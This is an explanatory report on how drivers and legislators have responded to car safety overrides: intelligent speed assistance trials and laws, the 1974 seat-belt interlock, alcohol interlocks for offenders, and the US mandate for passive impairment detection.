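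Manufacturers have a harder job gaining acceptance from drivers because drivers get less preparation than pilots. A squadron briefs its pilots on Auto GCAS before they fly with it, and they hear about it from colleagues whose judgement they respect. Many drivers first experience automatic braking when it activates on the road. A short demonstration when someone collects a new car, using a foam obstacle in an empty car park, would give them some of the experience that test pilots found persuasive. It should include a case in which the car brakes unnecessarily, so that drivers are less surprised the first time this happens on the road.

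The off switch may help, because it lets people try a system without committing to it. Auto GCAS and automatic braking also protect the person they override from an outcome that person wants to avoid. A device that stops someone from speeding or driving after drinking mainly prevents something they have chosen to do, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Good timing and a familiar manoeuvre won't be enough to make such a device popular.

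## Speed limiting in cars: from field trials to law

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), compulsory in new EU cars since July 2024, compares a car's speed with the road's limit, then warns the driver or restricts the car's speed. Several US states have also passed laws to impose it on repeat speeders.

### Finding the limit and acting on it

A car can find the speed limit with a camera that reads road signs, with a digital map and satellite positioning, or with both. The camera can pick up temporary signs at roadworks, but fog or a passing lorry may hide a sign. The map works where no sign is in view, but it goes out of date. Using both reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. ISA can't always distinguish signs for the car's own road from signs for one running beside it, according to *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), an article in the Polish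 newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

Passive ISA only warns the driver, with a light, a sound or a vibration. Active ISA reduces engine power or makes the accelerator pedal harder to press. Most active systems don't brake, so a car that enters a zone with a lower limit coasts down to it.

### The Swedish and British trials

The largest early trials involved about 5,000 vehicles in four Swedish towns between 1999 and 2002. Most of the devices only gave warnings, but nearly 300 vehicles in Lund had an accelerator pedal that pushed back at the speed limit, though the driver could press through it. Drivers in Lund kept to the limits better, and their journeys took no longer. Some forgot to slow down when the system wasn't active.

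The British trials of 2004 to 2006 give a fuller picture of when drivers overrule a limiter. In these trials, 79 people used a converted Skoda as their everyday car for six months (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008, *Executive Summary of Project Results*). ISA was off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last. The limiter prevented the accelerator from taking the car above the speed limit, and it braked gently on hills. Drivers could cancel it by pressing a red button or flooring the accelerator. It came back on when the car dropped below the limit or entered a new speed zone.

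The share of distance that people drove above the limit fell on every type of road except those with a 20 mph limit. The highest speeds dropped sharply, while average speeds changed much less. Lai and Carsten, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, describe how the usual bell-shaped spread of speeds became lopsided, bunched towards the high end. Most of the improvement disappeared in the last month, when drivers were without the limiter.

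Ratings of the system's usefulness and satisfaction with it both dipped when people first drove with it, but opinions improved with use. Usefulness ratings recovered, and satisfaction was highest after the researchers had switched the limiter off, which may partly reflect relief or goodwill towards the project. At the end, 54% of participants would have accepted a voluntary system in their own car, while 62% approved of requiring it in all new vehicles and 56% of making every driver use it. The gap between 54% and 62% is about six people in a group of 79, but it fits a common wish for other drivers to slow down.

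Not every driver comes to like a speed limiter with use. In a separate nine-week trial, one delivery driver used a truck with a similar limiter. He disliked it from the start and his trust in it kept falling, but he sped much less while it was on.

### Who overruled the limiter

British drivers overruled the limiter most on 70 mph roads, followed by 20 and 30 mph roads, where they were most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists. Men overruled it more than women, younger drivers more than older ones, and people who had said they intended to speed more than those who hadn't. Carsten and colleagues concluded that the drivers who would benefit most from the system were the most likely to overrule it.

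This is a weakness of limiters that drivers can override, but it is easy to overstate. The project's charts show that every group overrode the limiter for less than 12% of its total distance, and speeding fell in every group. People who intended to speed behaved much like the others on urban roads and differed mainly on motorways.

The more serious problem is that the trial's private motorists were volunteers who had answered newspaper adverts. People who would never volunteer to drive a speed-limited car would probably override the limiter more often, or switch it off for good if they could.

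### New York City's fleet

New York City began fitting active ISA to municipal vehicles in 2022. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles that had it with 270 similar ones that didn't, over 60 days before and after activation. The device stopped a vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph over the limit. Drivers could suspend it for 15 seconds with a dashboard button, for example to merge onto a highway, but they couldn't turn it off.

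City traffic is often too slow for anyone to speed, so the researchers counted only the time when a vehicle was travelling above the limit or no more than 5 mph below it.

| Share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with ISA | 3.17% | 1.14% |
| Similar vehicles without ISA | 3.13% | 3.43% |

That is a 64% reduction, or 67% after allowing for the increase among the vehicles without ISA. The time drivers spent up to 11 mph over the limit did not change. A city car could still travel at 36 mph in a 25 mph zone. GHSA's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* (2026), a guide from the association of US state highway safety offices, puts a pedestrian's risk of death at about 10% when a car hits them at 23 mph and about 50% at 40 mph. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest that the city try a threshold of 10% or 20% over the limit instead, which would be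 much stricter on slow streets.

City drivers seem to have overruled the device far less than the British drivers did. Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reports that they used the button hundreds of times in the first four months. The 50 cars then in the programme covered more than 133,400 miles in about five months, according to Route Fifty's *How One City is Cutting Down Speeding in Its Municipal Fleet* (2023). A 15-second suspension covers a quarter of a mile at 60 mph, so even 900 of them would account for less than 0.2% of that distance. The 11 mph allowance gave drivers less reason to use the button, and they knew that their employer tracked the vehicles.

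The city had about 700 vehicles with ISA by May 2026. In Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026), the official in charge of the fleet said that drivers rarely used the button after trying it out and had adapted well overall. He said the hardest part was driving at the limit when nobody else did. This is a manager's view of how employees feel, so it is weaker evidence than the British questionnaires.

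New York also tested 130 vehicles with a record of speeding. They spent 49% less time more than 11 mph over the limit, but slightly more time just below that threshold. Of the 61 vehicles with the worst driving beforehand, 59 improved, compared with 41 of the 61 with the best. The researchers took this to mean that ISA helps most with the worst drivers. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without ISA, because an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more typical one, and this test had no comparison group. The 49% reduction is still large, and suggests that a limiter works on habitual speeders when they can suspend it for only 15 seconds at a time.

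### What the European Union requires

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* lets carmakers choose among four forms of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), all of which must also show the speed limit.

| Form | What happens above the limit | Longest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Light and sound | A light flashes, then a sound follows | 5 seconds of sound |
| Light and pedal | A light flashes, then the pedal vibrates or pushes back | 12 seconds at the pedal |
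| Pedal alone | The pedal pushes back | 20 seconds |
| Speed control | The car reduces power to hold the limit | No maximum |

Many new cars in Europe comply with the law without limiting speed, because the cheapest way to comply is to give the driver a brief warning. A driver who settles at 10% over the limit sees a flashing light and, after about five seconds, hears a sound that lasts at most another five. The driver can then continue at the same speed without hearing it again.

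Speed control must start to act within 1.5 seconds and may slow the car at no more than 3 metres per second squared. The driver must be able to override it, for example by pressing the accelerator harder, and the carmaker can't require them to press it all the way down. Speed control then stays suspended until the car is back at the limit, the limit drops, or the driver fully releases the accelerator for more than six seconds.

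Drivers can also switch ISA off, but it comes back on each time they start the car. The regulation sets no minimum number of steps for switching it off, so a carmaker can provide a single button.

The most important unknown about the European rule is how many drivers use that button. Carmakers have to report how much of the time or distance people drive with ISA on and off, and how much they drive above the limit it has detected. National authorities had to combine these figures and send them to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. The Commission should publish them separately for each form of ISA, since drivers may tolerate a pedal that pushes back more or less than a repeated beep.

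### Wrong limits

To gain EU approval, a car must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and at least 80% on each of three types of road. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars for insurers, argues that this measure hides many of the mistakes drivers notice. It drove three cars on public roads and also checked whether each was right whenever the limit changed. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) gives the results for the best and worst cars.

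| | Correct by distance | Correct at each change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best car | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Worst car | 91.3% | 74.3% |

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the worst car as the MG ZS. It was wrong at about one speed limit change in four and still exceeded the EU's overall 90% standard. This can happen if the car corrects its errors soon enough. Suppose the limit changes every two miles, and the car gets a quarter of the changes wrong but corrects itself after 0.7 miles on average. It would then show the right limit for about 91% of the distance.

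The three cars show that the approval test can pass a car that makes frequent mistakes, though they are too few to show how accurate ISA is in general. Some of the cars also displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. Thatcham wants regulators to test performance at each change of limit and carmakers to filter out impossible values.

A wrong speed limit on a display is an irritation, but the consequences are more serious if the car acts on it. A car with speed control that wrongly detects a 50 mph limit on a 70 mph motorway could slow to 50 in about three seconds at the maximum permitted deceleration, with traffic close behind. New York's devices sometimes applied the wrong limit where roads ran in parallel or one above another, and staff had to correct the map by hand. A city can make such corrections for its own fleet, but a driver crossing Europe depends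 on the carmaker to make them.

Thatcham's findings, reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, suggest that errors may lead some drivers to switch ISA off, but the tests didn't measure how many do. Safety raters are starting to demand more than the law. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their European star ratings, is introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. In June 2026, IIHS published a draft test protocol, the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol*.

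### Where the 20% figure comes from

Campaigners often say that ISA would cut road deaths by 20%. The figure is a projection, which the European Transport Safety Council repeated in 2019. Researchers produce such estimates by measuring how ISA changes speeds in a trial and then applying a formula that links speed to crashes. In one common formula, the number of fatal crashes rises with the fourth power of average speed:

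fatal crashes after / fatal crashes before = (average speed after / average speed before)⁴

A 5% drop in average speed would prevent about 19% of fatal crashes, according to a formula relating average speed to crashes. The formula is based largely on roads where all the traffic sped up or slowed down, for example after a change in the speed limit, so it may not apply when only some cars have a limiter.

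Projections also vary widely with assumptions about use. Carsten and colleagues estimated that ISA would prevent 10% of fatal crashes in Britain between 2010 and 2070 if people bought it voluntarily, and 26% if its use became compulsory in 2045. The reduction would reach 42% once every vehicle obeyed every limit. The European PROSPER project projected reductions of 19% to 28% for voluntary adoption in six countries, roughly two to three times the British estimate for voluntary use.

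Some estimates of ISA's benefits are hard to believe. In its guide, GHSA applies two British projections to US roads and suggests that ISA could prevent 14,000 to 22,000 fatal crashes a year, but it attributes only 10,541 fatal crashes in 2023 to speeding. Police do miss some cases in which speed mattered, but they would have to miss a great many for the estimate to be right. A coalition of companies that provide active ISA helped pay for the guide.

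So far, researchers have measured ISA's effect on speeding. In London, buses on two routes spent 15% and 18% of their time above the limit in 20 mph zones before they had ISA, and 1% and 3% afterwards. These trials were far too small to measure deaths. The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles driven, and New York's vehicles had covered only 2.9 million miles with ISA by October 2024. The European rule will eventually allow a proper comparison if researchers can match crash records to the form of ISA in each car and to whether the driver had left it on. Until then, 20% is a plausible estimate for active ISA in wide use, but it is probably too high for a system that only beeps for five seconds.

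### Limiters for repeat speeders

US lawmakers have shown much more interest in limiting a few dangerous drivers than in limiting everyone. BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices* (2026) notes that California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 to require ISA in every new car. The bill's final version called only for a warning. By July 2026, eight states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on active limiters for repeat or extreme speeders, according to *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026) by the campaign group Families for Safe Streets. The states are Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, New York, Virginia and Washington.

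Virginia passed its law in 2025 and on 1 July 2026 became the first state to put such a programme fully into effect. Judges may order a limiter for reckless driving, which includes going 20 mph over the limit or faster than 85 mph. They must order one for at least 60 days when someone is convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026). Repeat offenders with enough demerit points can accept a limiter instead of losing their licence, as Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers' Cars* (2025) explains.

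Washington State requires habitual speeders to install a speed limiter to get a suspended licence back, Fortune reports. New York's law relies on camera violations rather than convictions, and covers any car with 16 or more in a year. Estimates of how many drivers it will affect range from 10,000 to 15,000 a year.

The limiter in these laws looks generous because it is compared with a suspended licence. The sponsor of Arizona's law told a hearing that the state was "already removing the privilege to drive", according to the trucking magazine Land Line, and presented the device as a way for people to keep getting to work. Suspension also often fails to stop people driving. The AAMVA's *Model Intelligent Speed Assistance Act 2026* (2026), a template from the association of US licensing authorities, cites research that about 75% of people with suspended licences keep driving.

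That statistic also suggests a weakness in the limiter, because someone willing to drive while suspended may be willing to borrow a car without one. In the British trial, drivers mostly returned to their old speeds once the device was switched off, so a 60-day order may prevent dangerous driving for 60 days and not much longer. Virginia's programme is too new to have shown results, and New York's habitual speeders were employees driving their employer's vehicles.

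Even a successful programme of this kind would have a limited effect on total deaths. If eligible drivers caused 10% of the 11,288 US deaths in speed-related crashes recorded for 2024, and limiters prevented two-thirds of those, the programme would save about 750 lives a year, or 2% of all road deaths. That would easily justify the cost of fitting limiters to a small number of cars, but it is a tenth of what advocates expect from ISA for all drivers.

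### What drivers say they would accept

IIHS asked a nationally representative sample of 1,802 US drivers whether they would find different kinds of ISA acceptable. Yahoodik et al. and GHSA report the results.

| Type of ISA | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Only warns the driver | 64% |
| Pedal pushes back above the limit | 50% |
| Prevents acceleration above the limit | 51.5% |
| Prevents acceleration from 1–2 mph above the limit | About one-third |

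Drivers objected more to strict limiters than to limiters in general. Support rose again when the limiter allowed drivers to go 10 mph over the speed limit, which is close to what New York chose. A co-author of GHSA's guide had a similar experience when testing active ISA in a pickup truck. With a threshold of 2 mph over the limit, the co-author kept checking the speedometer, but 5 mph on local roads and 10 mph on interstates felt natural.

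The wording of a question can change the answer a lot. In another US survey from 2025, 72% of drivers expressed concerns about using active ISA to slow drivers down, but nearly half approved of it for repeat offenders. This doesn't contradict the IIHS result, because a person can have concerns about a device and still find it acceptable.

In Britain, the road safety charity Brake surveyed 2,016 drivers in March 2025 and reported considerable support for mandatory features, including ISA. Someone who supports a feature that shows the limit and beeps may still refuse one that restricts the car's speed. Most people answering these surveys have never driven with a limiter, and the British trial suggests that their opinions would dip at first and then improve if they used one.

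### Whether drivers should be able to overrule it

The strongest safety evidence for letting drivers overrule the limiter concerns overtaking. A car that has to gain 50 metres on a truck travelling at 50 mph needs about 11 seconds at 60 mph, but less than six at 70 mph. A driver who starts overtaking and then finds that the car can't go faster spends longer on the wrong side of the road.

Carsten and colleagues tested how speed limiters affect overtaking, using 26 drivers in a simulator. Drivers overtook as often with a limiter they could overrule as they did without one. They made almost half as many attempts when they couldn't overrule it, but those attempts were more dangerous. Drivers more often ran out of road, and spent an extra second in the hatched area where the overtaking lane ended. Halving the number of attempts reduces the total risk unless each remaining attempt becomes about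 twice as risky. The experiment didn't measure crashes, so its results don't establish whether the drop in attempts outweighs the added danger of each one.

Errors in detecting the limit are a better reason to let drivers override the system. As long as some cars misread at least one in ten speed limit changes, a system with no override would regularly hold drivers at the wrong speed. The override can be short, since New York's 15 seconds is enough for the overtaking example and for most merges. The European rule is looser because a driver who overrides the system can stay above the limit for the rest of the journey.

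A hard limit makes more sense at a speed that no ordinary driver needs. Volvo has capped its new cars at 180 km/h (112 mph) since 2020, and the cap works without reading road signs. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes how a driver going 162 mph hit a Maryland police officer, who lost both legs. A cap like Volvo's could have prevented that speed, though perhaps not the crash. But it wouldn't stop someone from driving past a school at 50 mph, so it can only supplement a softer limit at the posted speed.

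The balance is different for convicted speeders, because a court already has good evidence that they will misuse an override. Removing the override entirely still carries some risk, since a limiter that detects the wrong speed limit can endanger people in the cars behind. New York's devices make a compromise possible, because fleet managers can change a single vehicle's settings remotely. A court could allow a short override, have the device record each use, and take the override away from a driver who abuses it.

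## Ignition interlocks and impairment detection: how the public responds

An ignition interlock keeps a car from starting or moving until the driver meets a condition, such as fastening a seat belt or passing a breath test. The United States tried a seat-belt interlock on nearly every new car in 1974, and courts and licensing authorities have long ordered alcohol interlocks for convicted drunk drivers. A 2021 federal law calls for all new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers without requiring them to do anything.

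### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time, according to Marist Poll. NHTSA wanted airbags or other restraints that required no action by the occupant. Carmakers wanted more time, and Ford offered an interlock instead. NHTSA rejected interlocks in 1970 as inconvenient and possibly unsafe, according to *Safety Sells*, IIHS's history of airbag regulation. In 1972 the agency accepted them as an interim measure for cars built from 15 August 1973, and nearly all carmakers chose them over automatic restraints.

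Earlier cars had a buzzer, which drivers silenced by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat. The interlock was harder to bypass because a sensor detected when someone sat down in a front seat, and the starter motor would not turn unless that person pulled out or fastened the belt after sitting down.

Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, reported observations of seat belt use in 19 US cities. The table shows use among drivers and front passengers in November and December 1974.

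| Belts worn | 1974 cars, with interlock | 1973 cars, with buzzer | Cars from before 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap and shoulder | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| Lap only | 10% | 23% | 11% |
| Neither | 49% | 72% | 84% |

The first row overstates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt that fastened the lap and shoulder straps together. Counting any belt use, the rate was 51% with the interlock and 28% with the buzzer. That difference was still large, but it was shrinking. In February 1974, 64% of people in the new cars had worn both belts.

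Drivers had learned how to get round the device. Of 2,226 interviewed by telephone, 33% said someone had disabled theirs, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% bypassed it in other ways, such as buckling the belt behind their back. A further 23% wanted to disable it, but most of them had put it off. People who drove the most were the most likely to have disabled it, so it no longer worked for many of the drivers who needed it most.

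Overall, 59% had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one. Drivers who bypassed it mostly said that the belt was inconvenient or uncomfortable, or that they were only making short trips. About one in nine gave opposition on principle as a main reason.

The interlock also stopped some cars from starting when the driver's belt was fastened. In the survey, 9% of drivers said this had happened to them. If carmakers sold about nine million cars with the device, that comes to roughly 800,000 drivers. Some of them may have buckled up before sitting down, which the circuit registered as an attempt to bypass it, and 43% of drivers had never received any instructions.

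### How Congress banned it

General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had asked NHTSA to drop the interlock because they feared it would be unreliable. NHTSA called their concerns speculative. By 19 October 1973, two months after production began, the agency had received more than 400 letters about the device and estimated that over 98% of them opposed it. In a newspaper column, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly admitted she had found a way to bypass "this ridiculous interlock system".

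In the House of Representatives, members told stories of stranded motorists and argued for freedom of choice. On 12 August 1974, three days before the interlock requirement's first anniversary, they voted 339 to 49 to abolish it. Time's *SAFETY* attributed the vote to the number and vehemence of constituents' letters. The Senate voted 64 to 21 against interlocks in September, and the ban became law on 27 October.

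The ban stopped NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to meet its standard. It also limited seat-belt buzzers to the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), a file of official advice to President Ford. The same law forbade garages to disable any required safety equipment except interlocks. A later test found that the eight-second reminder had almost no effect. Among rental-car drivers, 13.1% of those who had it wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

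In the same month as the House vote, NHTSA published an analysis estimating that interlocks in every car would prevent 7,000 deaths a year, with benefits worth about three to five times their cost. Even if those figures were right, they did not help the interlock, because it also irritated drivers, and the analysis could not price that irritation well.

The agency could have foreseen some of this. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one NHTSA-funded study that had tested the interlock on drivers before the rule took effect. In that study, which used rental cars, 56% of drivers with the interlock wore belts, only slightly more than the 49% to 51% of those who had only a reminder. About a third said they would disconnect such a system in their own car, almost exactly the share of interlocks that were eventually disabled. In another early test, 82% of people who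 had seldom or never worn belts approved of the interlock and wanted it in their next car, but those answers were a much poorer guide to how the public would respond than the question about disconnecting it.

Belt use did eventually rise, mainly because states passed laws requiring it and police enforced them. It had reached 75% nationally by the time of the Transportation Research Board's review. A fine leaves the final decision to the driver, who can still break the law and start the car when in a hurry. An interlock keeps the car from starting until the belt is fastened, without exception. This difference may explain why Americans came to tolerate belt laws after rejecting interlocks.

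The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still bars NHTSA from requiring a seat-belt interlock, but since 2012 the agency has been able to let carmakers use one to meet its standard.

### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

An alcohol interlock prevents the engine from starting until the driver gives a breath sample with little or no alcohol in it. The driver must give more samples during the journey. A failed sample can set off an alarm and goes on the driver's record, but the device doesn't stop a moving car.

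These devices work well while they are fitted. Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2011 and found that offenders with an interlock typically had about 67% fewer new arrests for drunk driving than similar offenders without one. In most of the studies, offenders could choose whether to have the device, and those who agreed may have been more careful to begin with. But a randomised trial in Maryland, which avoids that problem, also found that an interlock programme cut alcohol-related traffic offences by about two-thirds in the first year.

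Elder and colleagues found that after the interlocks were removed, drivers' arrest rates went back to about the same level as other offenders', much as speeding returned in the British trials once the limiters were off.

Interlocks have blocked 5.7 million starts since 2006, including 336,000 in 2025, according to a count by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) reported by Walford (2026) in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*. One driver who tries repeatedly can account for several of these. Even if each blocked start prevented a separate drunk trip, the 2025 figure would be about one for every 380 of the estimated 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. Most drunk drivers have no interlock because no court has ordered one.

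Restricting interlocks to offenders makes them more acceptable. A court has already found that the person drove drunk, and they have had a chance to defend themselves. The usual alternative is a suspended licence, so the interlock can look like a concession, as speed limiters do to repeat speeders. Voters who have never been convicted also don't expect to have one.

Blocks are also more likely to be correct when the device is used only for offenders. If an offender has drunk too much before one in every 50 attempts to start the car, and the device is 99.9% accurate, about 95% of its blocks would be correct. The earlier calculation for all US drivers gave 36% at the same accuracy. Some wrong blocks are easy to clear. Mouthwash can leave enough alcohol in a sober driver's mouth to cause a block, but the alcohol fades within minutes, so the driver can wait and blow again.

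Acceptance of interlocks still has limits. In August 2026, a California Senate committee removed a drunk-driving bill's interlock requirement for first-time offenders (KFI AM 640, *Lawmakers Gut Major DUI Reform Bill*, 2026). The bill had widespread support in the state capital, according to *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'* (Hepler and Lewis, 2026).

### What Section 24220 orders

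Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, extends the idea to everyone who drives a new passenger car. It came from a bill named after the Abbas family of Michigan. A drunk driver hit their car in 2019, killing the couple and their three children.

The section orders NHTSA to require technology that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment. The technology can monitor how the person drives for signs that they may be impaired, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit (0.08% in most states), or do both. It has to work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without direct action from anyone in the car.

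Requiring the sensor to be passive makes the law easier to accept but much harder to carry out. Few sober people would put up with blowing into a tube before every trip. But the tube makes an offender's interlock accurate because it gives the sensor a deep, undiluted breath from a known person. A passive sensor has to use whatever air reaches it, which may include a drunk passenger's breath.

NHTSA had to issue a final rule by November 2024 and missed that deadline. The law allows up to three more years if the agency can't yet write a standard that meets the general requirements for car safety rules, as long as it reports to Congress every year. Carmakers get at least two years to comply after the final rule is issued, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not bind them until at least the end of 2028.

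### Why there is still no rule

NHTSA told Congress in a February 2026 report that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. The agency has worked with carmakers on breath and touch sensors since 2008. Several states are testing a breath sensor in government vehicles, but the driver has to direct a breath at it, so it isn't passive.

Camera systems that monitor the driver's eyes and face are more common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA knew of one company that had announced a camera system for detecting alcohol impairment and hoped to put it into production cars. The agency also found that error rates near the legal limit were unacceptably high.

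A safety standard must also include a test that lets a carmaker determine for certain whether its car will pass. Drunk volunteers don't all breathe identically, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of an impaired person. The agency then has to learn how conditions inside a car affect the measurement, but it has no production cars with such sensors to study. Carmakers have little reason to build them before they know what the standard will be.

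NHTSA gave no date for a rule and wrote that its findings had not materially changed since December 2024. Its reasons are sound but incomplete, since a standard that nobody can meet would save no one, but the agency hasn't decided what accuracy would be good enough. Without that decision, it could call the technology unready indefinitely. Publishing a target would give sensor makers a goal that critics could also check.

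Safety ratings may bring the technology into cars sooner. By 2030, the criteria for IIHS's top award will include features that address risky behaviour such as impaired driving, and NHTSA is considering adding such features to its consumer ratings.

### The votes in Congress

On 22 January 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off money for the rule. NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026) reports that 160 Republicans supported the amendment, while 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats opposed it.

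Opponents kept trying to repeal the section. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania introduced a repeal bill in February 2025, but it remained in committee. In April 2026, Chip Roy of Texas proposed a one-sentence repeal as an amendment to a bill renewing a surveillance law, according to the Dallas Observer.

They had more success in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport and housing funding bill that would ban spending to develop the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports. Under the amendment, the transport secretary "may study" the technology instead, according to MADD (2026). The amendment's three sponsors included a Democrat, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez.

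A committee vote doesn't change the law. A funding ban would leave Section 24220 in law but allow nobody to carry it out, and would normally last only as long as the budget containing it. In late October, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reported that NHTSA had still issued no regulations.

When the House voted on the seat belt interlock in 1974, millions of constituents had already struggled with it in their own cars. The impairment-detection technology that the House protected in January 2026 has not yet stranded anyone, so that vote is weak evidence of how members would act if the technology began to keep people from driving.

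### "Kill switch" claims and stronger objections

Opponents call the technology a kill switch. Representative Keith Self of Texas told The Daily Signal that government should never be able to "remotely kill your car". Under Section 24220, equipment in the car itself detects impairment and restricts the car. The law doesn't order remote shutdown, and its definition of the technology doesn't include remote control, police access or a signal to the government. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) also rebut the related claim that the devices will arrive in 2027. That date probably comes from the law's original timetable, under which the requirement could have begun in late 2026.

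The fear of remote control still has some basis. Many new cars have a permanent data connection, and Tesla has used its cars' connection to turn off automatic braking remotely. A rule could require the impairment system to reject outside commands, but Congress didn't include that protection.

Other objections are harder to answer. Hoodline (2026) lists fears of false alarms, surveillance and cars that refuse to move in an emergency.

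False blocks are the most serious of these concerns, because NHTSA accepts that 99.9% accuracy could mean millions of errors a year. Massie exaggerated when he told the House that a car would disable itself if it detected bad driving, but the law does allow a system that detects impairment from driving performance. Such a system could wrongly classify a tired, ill or disabled driver as drunk.

Blocking an impaired driver can be dangerous in an emergency, even when the sensor is right. Someone who has had three glasses of wine may need to escape a wildfire or a violent partner, and driving may be the less dangerous choice. The law has no exception for emergencies, but it does allow the car to "limit" driving, so NHTSA could let a blocked driver make a short trip at low speed with the hazard lights flashing. Some drunk drivers would abuse this, but a car is much less deadly at 20 mph than at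 70.

A camera that monitors the driver's face on every trip raises privacy concerns because it could produce records that insurers, employers, divorce lawyers and the police would want. The car needs only a yes-or-no result from the sensor, so a rule could require the sensor to delete everything else. Section 24220 doesn't settle who may keep the data.

Perry objects that the car would shut down without due process. A refusal to start isn't a criminal penalty, but it can make someone miss a shift at work, and the driver can't contest it on the spot. Offenders ordered to use an alcohol interlock have at least had a hearing first.

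### Deaths and public support

In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. The latest toll appears slightly lower, at about 11,900, based on Walford's report that drunk-driving deaths are 17% above their 2019 level, which NHTSA put at 10,142. Many of the dead are passengers, pedestrians or people in other cars, so the case for overruling a drunk driver is stronger than the case for a seat-belt interlock, which mainly protects the person it inconveniences.

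MADD cites an IIHS estimate that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. That would be about 80% of drunk-driving deaths in 2023, so the estimate assumes that the technology stops nearly every drunk driver and that almost every car on the road has it. Americans keep cars for so long that it would take well over a decade from the first compliant models for almost every car to have the technology.

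Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost her sister's family in the 2019 crash, told the Associated Press that she measures time by the number of lives lost, according to FOX 21's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*. A simple calculation gives her impatience some support. NHTSA values a death at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year would be worth $141 billion annually, or about $620 for each of the 227 million wrong blocks in the earlier example. Most people would probably put a lower price on a delayed trip, although for a few the harm would be enormous. The calculation leaves out the price of the equipment and the injuries it would prevent. But the seat-belt interlock also passed a cost-benefit test, and the House voted to abolish it that same month.

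Surveys show majority support for alcohol detection in vehicles. In a 2009 survey for IIHS, 64% of US residents thought having it in all vehicles was a good idea if the technology was reliable, but only 42% wanted it in their own. Johns Hopkins researchers reported in 2023 that nearly two-thirds of adults supported requiring it.

Survey questions that tell people to assume the technology is reliable remove the main objection to it. Wording can also reduce support. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one, but the alternative was described as policies that "force" people to behave differently. The rental-car study suggests it would be more useful to ask people whether they would disconnect the system. Pollsters could also ask how many wrongly blocked trips a year people would tolerate, since NHTSA has yet to choose that figure.

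### The three devices compared

| | Seat-belt interlock | Alcohol interlock for offenders | Section 24220 technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it restricts | Everyone in the front of a new car | People with a drunk-driving case against them | Everyone who drives a new car |
| Innocent people blocked | 9% of drivers reported it | Probably a small share of blocks | Unknown, but millions a year are possible |
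| Way out in an emergency | Fasten the belt, or on many cars press a button under the bonnet for one start | A sober companion can take the test and drive | None in the law |
| Who controls the data | It kept none | The court or licensing authority | The law leaves this open |

The seat-belt interlock was the easiest of these systems to satisfy, since drivers only had to buckle up, but the public still rejected it because it made demands on nearly everyone several times a day. Most of the drivers it stopped were in fact unbelted. Passive impairment detection would have the opposite problem, because a sober driver might not notice it for months and would then first encounter it when it mistakenly judged them to be impaired.

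The design should therefore focus on avoiding blocks on sober drivers, and the breath testers used for offenders offer a way to do it. A car could screen every driver with a passive sensor and require a breath test only from those it flags. If the sensor wrongly flagged one sober trip in 100, the breath test was wrong one time in 1,000 and the errors were independent, the car would wrongly block about 2.3 million trips a year instead of 227 million. People just under the limit would still have trouble, because both tests measure alcohol. Everyone else who was wrongly flagged could clear the error in a few seconds. The law requires passive detection, but its definition doesn't clearly forbid a second test that lets drivers show they are sober.
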